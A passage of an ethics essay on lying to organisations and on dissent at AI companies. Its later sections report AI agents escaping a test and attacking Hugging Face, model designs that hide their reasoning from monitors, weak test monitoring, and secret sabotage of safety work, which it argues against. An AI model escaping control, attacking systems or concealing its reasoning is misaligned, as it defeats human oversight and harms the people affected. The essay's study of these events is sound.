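Lincoln is her example of the confusion. He could be said to have saved 265 of the 303 men a military commission wanted to hang after unfair trials, but he had the power to stop all the executions. Prince says that he first looked for men convicted of rape, found only two, and widened the criteria because he wanted a number that was neither too lenient nor too cruel.

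Prince's conditions are harder to apply to Lösener. She says that he did reduce evil, because he did everything he could with little power. But she also says that officials must resign if their post requires them to contribute directly to an atrocity, whatever good it lets them do. Lösener wrote the laws, so he seems to have failed that condition long before the sterilisation letter. If Prince means the condition strictly, Lösener should have resigned in 1935, and the people he protected might have suffered. If she makes an exception for officials with little power, most people who have used the lesser-evil argument could claim it.

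### A doctor who writes "severe"

Lösener and Moltke both misled the governments they worked for, and neither could have done much without doing so. A less extreme case makes it easier to judge whether a good purpose can justify this. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient with moderate depression needs three more months of therapy. The insurer pays for that much only if the depression is severe, so the doctor records it as severe.

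Immanuel Kant would have forbidden the doctor to falsify the record. In a short essay of 1797, he argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. He thought that a person who tells the truth is not to blame for the murder, but that a liar is responsible for whatever follows from the lie. On this view, if the patient later loses a job as a pilot because of the false record, the doctor must answer for it. She may instead appeal to the insurer or treat the patient for free.

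Kant's wider theory gives two reasons against the lie. First, a person should act only on a principle that everyone could follow. If all doctors wrote "severe" whenever they wanted therapy paid for, insurers would stop believing the word and the lie would no longer work. Second, nobody should use people merely as tools. The insurer's reviewer can't agree to what the doctor is doing, because he doesn't know about it.

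The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in a 1986 paper that these two reasons give different answers about the murderer. He is hiding his purpose and assumes that you don't know it, so he would believe the lie even if everyone lied to such murderers. The rule about universal principles therefore allows the lie, while the rule against using people forbids it. Korsgaard proposed that the stricter rule should govern ordinary life, but that a person dealing with evil may fall back on the looser one, because otherwise bad people could exploit good people's honesty.

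On Korsgaard's view, whether the doctor may lie depends largely on whether the insurer is honest. If it promises to cover all necessary care and secretly tells its reviewers to refuse a fifth of valid claims, it resembles the murderer. If it openly sold a cheap policy that excludes long therapy for moderate depression, the doctor is facing a rule she thinks is too stingy, and Korsgaard's exception doesn't apply. Even when the insurer is dishonest, the principle might fail the looser rule. Unlike the murderer, who comes to the door once, an insurer deals with the same doctors for years and can audit their records, so it would find out if they all lied.

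Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) starts from a presumption against lying, so the doctor must first look for an honest way to get the treatment. If there is none, she should ask whether she could defend this kind of lie to a public of reasonable people, including people in the position of those deceived. The public would judge the general practice, as it might approve of unmarked police cars without knowing where they are, so she wouldn't have to tell the insurer in advance.

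Wynia found the public "unperturbed" by doctors who deceive insurers, but people who imagine themselves as the patient are only part of Bok's audience. It also includes policyholders whose premiums pay for the therapy, and patients whose own doctors told the truth and got nothing. They might well accept a lie in an emergency, when the patient could die before an appeal was heard, but they would be less likely to let every doctor write "severe" whenever she thought it best.

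### Dirty hands

Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands* (1948) is more sympathetic to the liar. Simpson's *Integrity* uses it to introduce the question of whether politics requires people to do wrong. The communist leader Hoederer plans an alliance with nationalists that he means to break later, and is willing to deceive his own comrades about it. Hugo, a young idealist, is appalled. Hoederer tells him that staying pure is an excuse for doing nothing, and asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?"

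A utilitarian would say that if Hoederer's lies have the best results, he has done nothing wrong. According to Simpson, a utilitarian may regret having to do such things but shouldn't feel guilty. Michael Walzer disagreed in a 1973 essay on dirty hands. His best-known example is a politician who orders the torture of a prisoner to find hidden bombs. Walzer thought this could be the right decision and still be a moral crime. He thought a good politician would know he was guilty, and that ideally there would be some way to punish him.

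If Walzer is right, the doctor might be justified in writing "severe" and still have wronged the people she deceived. This describes how many conscientious people feel about such lies, though some philosophers find it contradictory to blame someone for doing what she ought to do. Walzer's view also has a practical advantage, because a doctor who still sees the lie as a wrong has a reason to look for another way next time, or to campaign against the rule. The army officers who invented counselling dates, by contrast, no longer thought of it as lying. It is hard to punish the doctor, though, since nobody else knows what she did.

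### Judging one's own case

All these views except Kant's leave the doctor to decide whether her case is an exception, and she is poorly placed to judge. She sees her patient but not the other policyholders, and she may earn money from the therapy. Bok stressed that liars tend to overrate their good reasons and underrate the damage to trust.

Even modest errors in judging who needs treatment can greatly reduce the share of lies that help. Suppose an insurer refuses therapy to 100 of a doctor's patients, and 20 of them need it. She recognises 18 of the 20, but wrongly believes that 16 of the other 80 need it too. If she lies to the insurer for everyone she believes needs the therapy, she lies for 34 patients, of whom only 18 (53%) need it. If she lies only when a second doctor agrees, and he is exactly as accurate but makes his mistakes independently, she lies for about 16 patients who need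 the therapy and 3 who don't, which raises the share to about 84%.

A second opinion helps less if the second doctor earns money in the same way as the first, or is a friend who always agrees. People who are deceiving an organisation have good reasons not to tell anyone. This is a serious problem for principled deception in general, because the secrecy that protects them also prevents others from correcting them.

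However, people who obey also judge themselves kindly. Betty Vinson told herself that an admired finance chief must know better, and J, the railway scheduler, decided that the trains' cargo was none of his business. A doctor who lets her patient go without treatment may tell herself she is being honest when she is mainly afraid of an audit. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust any conclusion that suits the person who reaches it. It supports a strong presumption against lying, but not Kant's absolute ban.

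### Whether to work at an AI company

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree in the same way about working for the companies that build it. They also disagree about whether the companies' work makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued randomly assigned sides, so their arguments may not reflect their own opinions. Both assumed that the companies were risking human extinction or a permanent takeover.

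Lawrence argued that joining an AI company is wrong. A new employee mostly helps the company build more powerful systems, since even research meant to make AI safer often makes it more useful and easier to sell. High pay and the respect of colleagues make it hard to think clearly, and ideas such as pausing development become unthinkable. People who plan to gain influence and use it later keep finding reasons to wait. Much useful work, such as testing AI systems independently or advising governments, doesn't require joining.

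Ben argued that joining is sometimes right. Someone might have a specific plan for preventing a catastrophe, and he thought even a 10% chance of success would be enough. Someone strong-willed might limit the damage from inside and then resign publicly when something especially bad happened. A senior person could use the position to tell the public how dangerous the technology was. Ben was less sure about joining just so that someone who opposed the danger had some power. If everyone reasoned that way, he said, half the staff might oppose the project while it depended on their work. He suggested keeping such people's share of the company's resources below 5%.

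This quantifies Arendt's point about support. It also lets a potential employee check her own reasoning by asking what would happen if everyone with her views joined.

The two ended up fairly close, agreeing that joining could be right in principle but that few people were in a position to make it so, perhaps fewer than ten of the thousands who had joined citing safety. They were guessing, and they assumed that the companies' work is dangerous. But suppose that 2,000 people had joined for that reason and 10 were right. Someone who knew only that she felt as sure as the rest would have a one in 200 chance of being right, so she would need better evidence than her own confidence.

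Ben proposed that, before joining, she publish a list of things that would make her leave and name three outsiders to question her every quarter. She would promise to resign if two of them told her to. He thought nobody could ethically work for an employer who wouldn't hire anyone on those terms. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to such an arrangement or get hired if they did, but Ben and Lawrence agreed that somebody should try it. The arrangement would also have helped Lösener, who had no agreed point at which to stop.

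A reader objected that both men had ignored the risk that a less careful rival may take the lead, a point one of Kovařík's readers also made. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The reader thought they had been right to join, given what they knew. But Germany turned out to be nowhere close, so the example also shows how easily people can overestimate a rival. An engineer who joins one AI company because another is more dangerous should ask what evidence would change her mind, and whether she would notice it once she worked there.

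### Working badly in secret

Some critics of AI companies have suggested that staff who disapprove should stay and secretly do poor work. This could mean very different things. An engineer might do only what her contract requires, which deceives nobody unless she pretends to be trying harder. She might write slow, careless code and claim it was her best or, at the extreme, plant a hidden fault.

The best case for working badly starts from what she promised. An employment contract exchanges certain work for pay, and most employees don't promise to pursue their chief executive's goals. If the company recruited her with a promise to benefit humanity and then abandoned it, the company broke the understanding first. Korsgaard's exception would be relevant if the company had deliberately misled her. And if the work endangers everyone, slowing it down is in her colleagues' interest too.

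The case against it is that every agreement includes an unspoken promise not to cheat the other side. Her colleagues rely on her work, and they have not deceived her. She also fails Bok's requirement to look for an honest alternative first, because she can resign, and engineers with her skills can usually earn a good living elsewhere. Moltke's secrecy is easier to defend because he would have been killed for open opposition.

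Secretly doing bad work may also cause harm beyond helping a less careful rival. A hidden fault in a powerful system could be dangerous, and careless safety research would be worse than none if people relied on the results.

Bok's public would have to consider the practice in general, not only when the cause is good. If an engineer may secretly do poor work because she thinks her company is moving too fast, a colleague who thinks safety tests are a harmful delay may secretly do the tests poorly. Both would be sincere, and managers, regulators and the public could not tell which results to trust. An engineer who openly refuses a task does not create this problem, because everyone can see what she has left undone.

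## What staff at AI developers have faced

People dispute whether any company that builds advanced AI is an unethical system. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over an attack in July by its experimental AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). Hundreds of them had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed before safety. If he is right, premise 1 of the two-outcome claim is roughly true of OpenAI. However, no court had tested the allegation, and OpenAI answered that it had investigated the attack openly and that every major AI developer had met the same problem.

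Staff who object to what AI developers do have different concerns. Some fear that AI could kill everyone, some oppose selling it to armed forces, and some think their company tests it carelessly. A company might be unethical in one of these respects and behave well in the others.

The known cases are a poor sample, like the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. The public hears mainly about people who lost their jobs, resigned with a statement or signed a letter, and not about those who got their way in a meeting or successfully deceived their employer.

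### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It traces the dispute to an argument about how AI models reason.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check what the model is doing. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability, with Wang as a co-author. The next summer, staff at some AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a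 link to it in an OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent it to Greenblatt, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app.

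On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused. Within weeks the company was looking for the source of a leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff saw that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

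Each of them reports being given a different reason for being fired. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR, quotes what they wrote online. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

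OpenAI has said that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's phrase "breach of trust" and notes that the company gave no further details. OpenAI later told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. By the end of the month it cited a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but still gave no details. A spokeswoman said that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

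### What the dismissals leave unproven

Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast on careers and global risks, thinks the reasons OpenAI gave for the dismissals were probably pretexts. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he points out that the reasons were weak and different for each person, even though OpenAI held the three meetings at the same time. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but a company investigating one leak might also find a different breach by each suspect, and fire them all at once so that none could warn the others. Employers also often keep quiet about why they dismissed someone, for legal reasons that have nothing to do with guilt.

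The messages that might have cleared or incriminated the three no longer exist. The fact that they were set to disappear is stronger evidence of leaking if few innocent people use that setting. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a given researcher is the leaker, and that 80% of leakers would set their messages to disappear. If only 10% of innocent researchers do the same, finding the setting on her phone raises the chance to 47%. If 60% of innocent researchers do, it rises only to 13%. Korbak says the setting is basic good practice throughout Silicon Valley, in which case the lower figure is closer to the truth.

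A rule against discussing model designs with outsiders isn't suspicious in itself. When Anthropic, a rival developer, agreed that autumn to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, it also told its own staff not to share model architectures. But the researchers' safety worry was about model architectures. Someone who thinks a new design will hide a model's reasoning can't explain the danger in detail without describing the design, so a policy written to protect trade secrets also covers much of what a safety researcher would want to say. Balesni responded by removing the secrets first, and the two sides may simply disagree about whether he and the others removed enough.

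All three deny secretly passing on the design, and OpenAI has published no evidence that they did. If one of them had done so to warn the public, that would have been principled deception. By their own account, they had objected openly for months to colleagues, an executive and a board member. If OpenAI fired them for objecting, that supports premise 3, but driving out open objectors isn't one of the claim's two outcomes. If it fired them for being careless with secrets, we can learn little from the case about ethical people in particular.

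Balesni isn't sure what happened. He said that part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a hard summer. This third possibility doesn't require misconduct by the researchers or a plan to silence them.

The true reason for the firings may matter less to the remaining staff than what they believe it was, as Betty Vinson's case showed. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties, and Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is going on. The only published evidence of this fear comes from the three people OpenAI fired, so the fear may be exaggerated. OpenAI tried to counter it with an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

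On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI, asking it to explain by 13 November what the three former employees had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The three objected publicly that the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their objections in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

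The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a similar earlier case, in which OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document. Here too, the company and the researcher disagree about how sensitive the information was, and outsiders cannot check.

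### Promises never to criticise

Companies can also use contracts to discourage criticism, even from people who have already left. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company withdrew the condition after the news broke. American senators later questioned it about its non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Whistleblower Network News reported that employees had been worried about how little time the company allowed for safety testing, the kind of concern such agreements can keep from the public. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers, thought the senators were asking for too little to undo the agreements' effect on staff.

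A similar dispute arose at Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, in the autumn of 2026. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work, and that her contract forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just resigned, posted the wording of a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports his complaint that the agreement forbade all criticism for ever and made no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing that the law protects from retaliation.

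Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of them discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". They had signed these contracts, so some had presumably forgotten the clause or never noticed it.

In response, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on criticising the company ends when they leave. Existing contracts still contain the lifetime clause, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current employees want Google to delete it. The executive's assurance offers some protection, but a former employee would be relying on an internal message, and a later executive could take a different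 view.

British law already overrides such a clause when someone makes a protected disclosure. One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce it and thought that, if it couldn't, the clause was there "to basically intimidate people". The clause may have that effect even if nobody at Google intended it. Someone who wants to write an article about the risks of AI has to work out whether it would count as a protected disclosure. If she gets this wrong, she could face an expensive legal dispute with one of the largest companies in the world, a risk she can avoid by not writing the article.

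The order of events is relevant to premise 3. Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed. After he and Liguori went public, Google gave way on part of it within nine days. His September complaint may have started some of the changes, since Google said only that it had updated its terms "recently". But it appears that publicity worked after the official channel had failed. Going public was also an option mainly for people who had resigned, and Liguori had to disregard her contract to do it.

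### Strain, and being sidelined

Many people who worry about AI leave their companies without being fired or making a public statement. In a reply to *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee who writes under the name leogao said that many people who take the risk of human extinction seriously refuse to join OpenAI at all. Those who do join and care a lot often become very stressed, and leave largely because of it. The employee thought that OpenAI rarely fired anyone for caring about the risk, and that only Aschenbrenner had arguably lost his job for *acting* on it, in complicated circumstances. Most of the others left because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

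This is one person's impression from late 2025, before the dismissals of Balesni, Korbak and Wang, but it agrees reasonably well with some older figures. Fortune (2024) reported that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks), and that only about 16 were left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, said that those who left had not coordinated their departures and that people were "individually giving up". This describes exhaustion well, but Kokotajlo was already a strong critic of the company, and people also leave jobs for better ones.

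The same reply contains some evidence about how a person's work can change while she stays. According to leogao, safety research at OpenAI gets far more support if it also improves the models or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product that the company already sells. Researchers choose their projects accordingly. As a result, leogao thought, much of the work used the vocabulary of making future, far more powerful AI safe, but was really about the current product. A researcher could reach that point one sensible compromise after another. Whether this is assimilation depends on whether she still thinks the original problem matters more, and nobody has asked her. (leogao was fairly relaxed about it, on the grounds that a company has to put its resources where they are useful.)

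Growth alone can also change how common a belief is among a company's staff. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year that leogao had worked there. A hypothetical company might have 400 employees, of whom 100 are seriously worried about extreme risks. If it doubles every year and no worried people join, it has 3,200 employees after three years, and the original 100 make up about 3% of them. If a fifth of the worried people also leave each year, the share falls to 1.6%. No one has changed their mind in either case, though an outsider might think that the company had worn down its staff's convictions.

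Some commenters found it hard to believe that most of OpenAI's staff might not take seriously a danger that their leaders talk about in public. leogao replied that for most people a job is just a job, and that few people at Waymo have strong beliefs about the future of self-driving cars. One commenter objected that OpenAI had not started out like that. If people with strong views on safety felt unwelcome and left, or never applied, the company had in effect filtered them out.

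Technology workers described similar frustrations in earlier interviews. Sanna Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), studied people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These employees struggled to be heard when everyone was working towards a launch. Their work was hard to express in the metrics that managers rewarded, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they relied on. David Gray Widder and colleagues, in *It's about Power* (2023), found that even fairly powerful software engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns, partly because they worried about their livelihoods. Neither study followed its participants over time, so neither shows how many later became exhausted or came to share the company's view. Both also predate the present arguments about extreme risk.

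### Resigning with a statement

Three people who resigned in the autumn of 2026 publicly explained why. Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports the statement Coxon posted on 7 September. He thought that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

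Coxon had already tried leaving one company for another. But an engineer who objects to a race between companies can only get out of it by leaving the leading developers altogether.

Liguori and Kirsch complained instead about military uses of Google's technology. Liguori told the BBC that the company's push into military AI made her feel "ashamed to work at Google", according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. She mentioned a classified deal with the Pentagon and a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with computing. Kirsch doubted that Google could monitor how the American military used its technology, especially in classified settings. Google answered that it checks its public-sector contracts against its AI principles, that employees have channels for raising concerns, and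 that its policies forbid retaliation.

The two-outcome claim doesn't cover any of the three, because they didn't stay. Liguori seems to have kept her standards throughout her three years there, and she used her departure to say what she thought. That counts against treating her shame as moral distress and concluding that the job wore her down until she left. All three also had skills in great demand. Their resignations show that a research engineer in London can easily escape premise 4, but not whether a content moderator or an office manager at the same company could.

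### Objecting in public and staying

The strong reading is harder to reconcile with what two people wrote after Coxon's statement, under their own names and while still employed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

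Marks also wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. One would expect the opposite if these companies promoted only people who don't ask awkward questions. The companies may still not act on the concern, since worried researchers may trust their own company more than its rivals.

In July, after the Hugging Face attack, a much larger group of staff at the leading AI companies had already published an open letter, which became known as "Pacing the Frontier". It called for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI so that safety work could keep up. More than 1,300 employees signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Wang also signed it, and she and her two colleagues say that she coined the word "pacing" for the idea.

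In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, endorsed the idea of pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators more access. Coxon had resigned between the letter and these statements, so the letter may not have been their only cause. Still, more than a thousand people criticised the direction of their own industry under their own names, and within two months their bosses agreed with them. Premise 3 therefore seems to have been false for this objection.

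However, this objection was unusually easy for a company to accept. The letter called for everyone to slow down, so no company would fall behind its competitors, and it didn't accuse any signatory's employer of a specific wrong. An executive can agree with the letter and keep building until the others stop. On 28 August, between the letter and the endorsements, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training, however, while they investigated what their models had done.

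Specific complaints could fare worse than the open letter. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees correctly identified a serious problem and told the right people, but changed nothing. Nobody seems to have punished them. Acting on their warning would have delayed a product, which the open letter did not do by itself.

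Some researchers can do more than sign letters because they are so hard to replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after scientists, and loose rules that let them argue in public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting bills in Illinois and California. OpenAI says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, but it could also have changed course for political reasons as public hostility to AI grew.

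The expectation that a replacement would comply is a much weaker reason for an employee to give in when there is no replacement. Wiblin argues that pressure from staff has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort put in, partly because the companies fear their employees will decide they work for the bad guys. He advocates this kind of pressure and might be expected to think so, but the scarcity of good researchers makes his explanation plausible. The protection this scarcity gives staff would probably weaken if the companies needed fewer researchers or came to find particular critics more trouble than they were worth.

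Staff also have to know what their company is doing before they can object to it. Wiblin's own example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. He thinks the law would have made it very hard for any government to halt a dangerous AI project. Most employees had presumably never seen the draft, so they could hardly argue against it. After it leaked and people attacked it online, Amodei conceded the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft.

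### The cases that nobody hears about

Hubinger, Marks and the signatories who kept their jobs are the best available evidence against the strong reading, because they stayed and objected openly. Their cases refute it only if their companies are unethical systems, which people dispute, and if they remain well and keep their standards. A few months is too short to tell whether they will, since Vinson kept making false entries for eighteen months before she refused.

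Testing the weak reading also requires rates, which the public cases don't provide. Three dismissals would be alarming if ten people at OpenAI had worked closely with outside safety groups, but less so if several hundred had raised concerns and kept their jobs. The cases provide even less evidence about principled deception, which AI staff may practise even though no examples have been confirmed.

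The number of public critics does not show which company treats its staff worst. OpenAI has had many critics, but its researchers have also been free to argue online. DeepMind's British staff had signed contracts with a lifelong ban on criticism, so a long silence from them would have been poor evidence that they were content.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. A complete answer would provide one missing number, how many people OpenAI had fired for raising such concerns. Counting the people who raised concerns and suffered no consequences would require an anonymous survey of staff at several companies, and some of them would first want to know whether their contracts allowed them to answer.

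## Incentives and rules that let AI staff act ethically in the open

An engineer at an AI company who reports a problem under her own name should end up no worse off than a colleague who says nothing, or one who secretly works around the company. Catching more of the deceivers could technically meet this aim, but it would only drive people from deception into silence. The rules have to make honesty a better choice, and protecting people who speak up isn't enough to do that. The chemist at the water company would still have preferred deception if objecting had been safe, because her objection was so unlikely to work.

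Rules and incentives can make objections more likely to succeed, make retaliation rarer or less harmful, or make it easier to leave. They also have to protect people who turn out to be wrong. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety test is faulty, and checking it would take a day. Her company should want to hear from her, even though she is probably wrong. If it protects only people who turn out to be right, she will wait until she is sure. But the protection needs limits, because someone who expects to be fired for poor work might raise an objection to make herself harder to fire.

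### Pay and shares

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning an employee receives them in stages as long as she stays. Suppose an engineer joins with a grant of shares worth $2 million, half of which vest in her first two years, and the share price rises fivefold in that time. She now owns shares worth $5 million and will receive another $5 million if she stays two more years. If a rival offers her $1 million a year, leaving will cost her $3 million over those two years. She therefore has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel that could end in her dismissal, even though nobody has threatened her.

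OpenAI's old exit terms also put shares that people had already earned at risk. A contract that rules this out lets people leave, and speak afterwards, without losing those shares. Unvested shares are harder to protect, because they are partly payment for work not yet done. A company could promise that if it dismisses someone who has recorded a safety objection, her shares will keep vesting for a year unless an outside arbitrator finds that it had good cause. The engineer would then keep $2.5 million of the $5 million. Some people would file objections when they expected to be dismissed, and the arbitrator would have to identify those cases.

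Earlier vesting also helps. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares to vest, partly so that they would take risks without fearing dismissal before any shares vested. OpenAI was presumably thinking of technical risks, but the same fear could keep a new employee quiet about a bad safety test.

Staff of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market, in what KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes as possibly the biggest listing ever. Employees who can sell their shares can afford to resign. But a listing also lets colleagues see each day how dissent affects the value of their own shares. If a public warning lowers the share price by 2%, a colleague with $5 million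 in shares loses $100,000 and can blame the employee who gave the warning.

The multitask model suggests that people who test for dangers should earn a fixed salary, so that they gain nothing from a quick launch. Pay that includes shares isn't fixed, because a delayed launch can reduce the shares' value. Paying testers entirely in cash would solve that problem, but they might then earn far less than the engineers whose work they check, and the company would struggle to hire good testers.

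### Contracts that allow criticism

A company gives up almost nothing by removing a non-disparagement clause, and its staff can then criticise it without fearing a lawsuit. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They accepted that companies should protect trade secrets, but wanted them to promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

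Google's new contracts at DeepMind fall well short of this because they lift the ban on criticism only when an employee leaves. A newly hired engineer has to resign before criticising Google in public, so the contract pushes out people who would otherwise object openly and stay.

Even without such a clause, a confidentiality agreement can have much the same effect. An engineer who may criticise her company but may not mention any facts about its models can say little more than that she is worried. The Hindustan Times reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can deal with outside auditors. A useful rule would name the auditors and list the few subjects that are off limits, so that an employee could check it before she spoke. It would also help an honest employer. If the three researchers had broken such a rule,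 OpenAI could have pointed to it without revealing any secrets.

### Promotions and safety scores

Companies that want managers to care about safety can tie their pay to it. In 2024, after serious breaches of its systems, Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in security. The danger is that managers will improve whatever is measured without improving safety.

Suppose a team receives a bonus of 10 if it reports no serious safety failures in a quarter, and it finds one. If it reports the failure, it loses the bonus. If it keeps quiet, auditors have a one in five chance of finding out, and the team then pays a penalty instead of receiving the bonus. The penalty has to exceed 40 to make reporting the better choice financially, because at 40 the expected gain from keeping quiet (0.8 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 40). If the auditors catch half of all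 hidden failures, any penalty above 10 is enough. A company that can't check much would need penalties so harsh that people might be afraid to look for failures at all. If the company instead pays staff for each failure they find, they will fill the list with trivial ones.

Promotion can reward people over a longer period. At the companies Jackall studied, nobody kept track of who had decided what. An AI company could keep a dated record of each serious objection, who overruled it and why, and show it to promotion panels years later. An engineer whose objection had proved right would get the credit, and a manager who had overruled her would have to account for that decision.

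This would work better for ordinary faults than for rare disasters. An engineer who correctly gives a release a 5% chance of causing serious harm will look wrong 19 times out of 20. Even after 20 such warnings, there is about a 36% chance that none will have come true. The panel would have to judge whether her evidence was good, which takes expertise and more time than counting correct warnings. Company lawyers may also discourage people from writing objections down, because a court could later demand to see them.

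### People who can stop the work

The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring had no power to stop the tests. By contrast, Toyota gave its factory workers a cord that any of them could pull to call for help with a fault, and the line stopped if the fault couldn't be fixed quickly. Pulling the cord was routine, and most stops were short.

Suppose an AI company's training run costs $2 million a day and a safety officer can halt it for two days. Considering only the money, she should do so whenever a suspected fault has more than a 0.4% chance of causing a billion dollars of harm that the halt would prevent. At that threshold, nearly all of her halts will prove unnecessary. Colleagues who see only the lost days will complain, and a chief executive who can remove her will be tempted to do so. Her power is therefore more useful if only the board can remove her.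 She would also be readier to call a halt when unsure if it ended automatically unless she gave written reasons to extend it.

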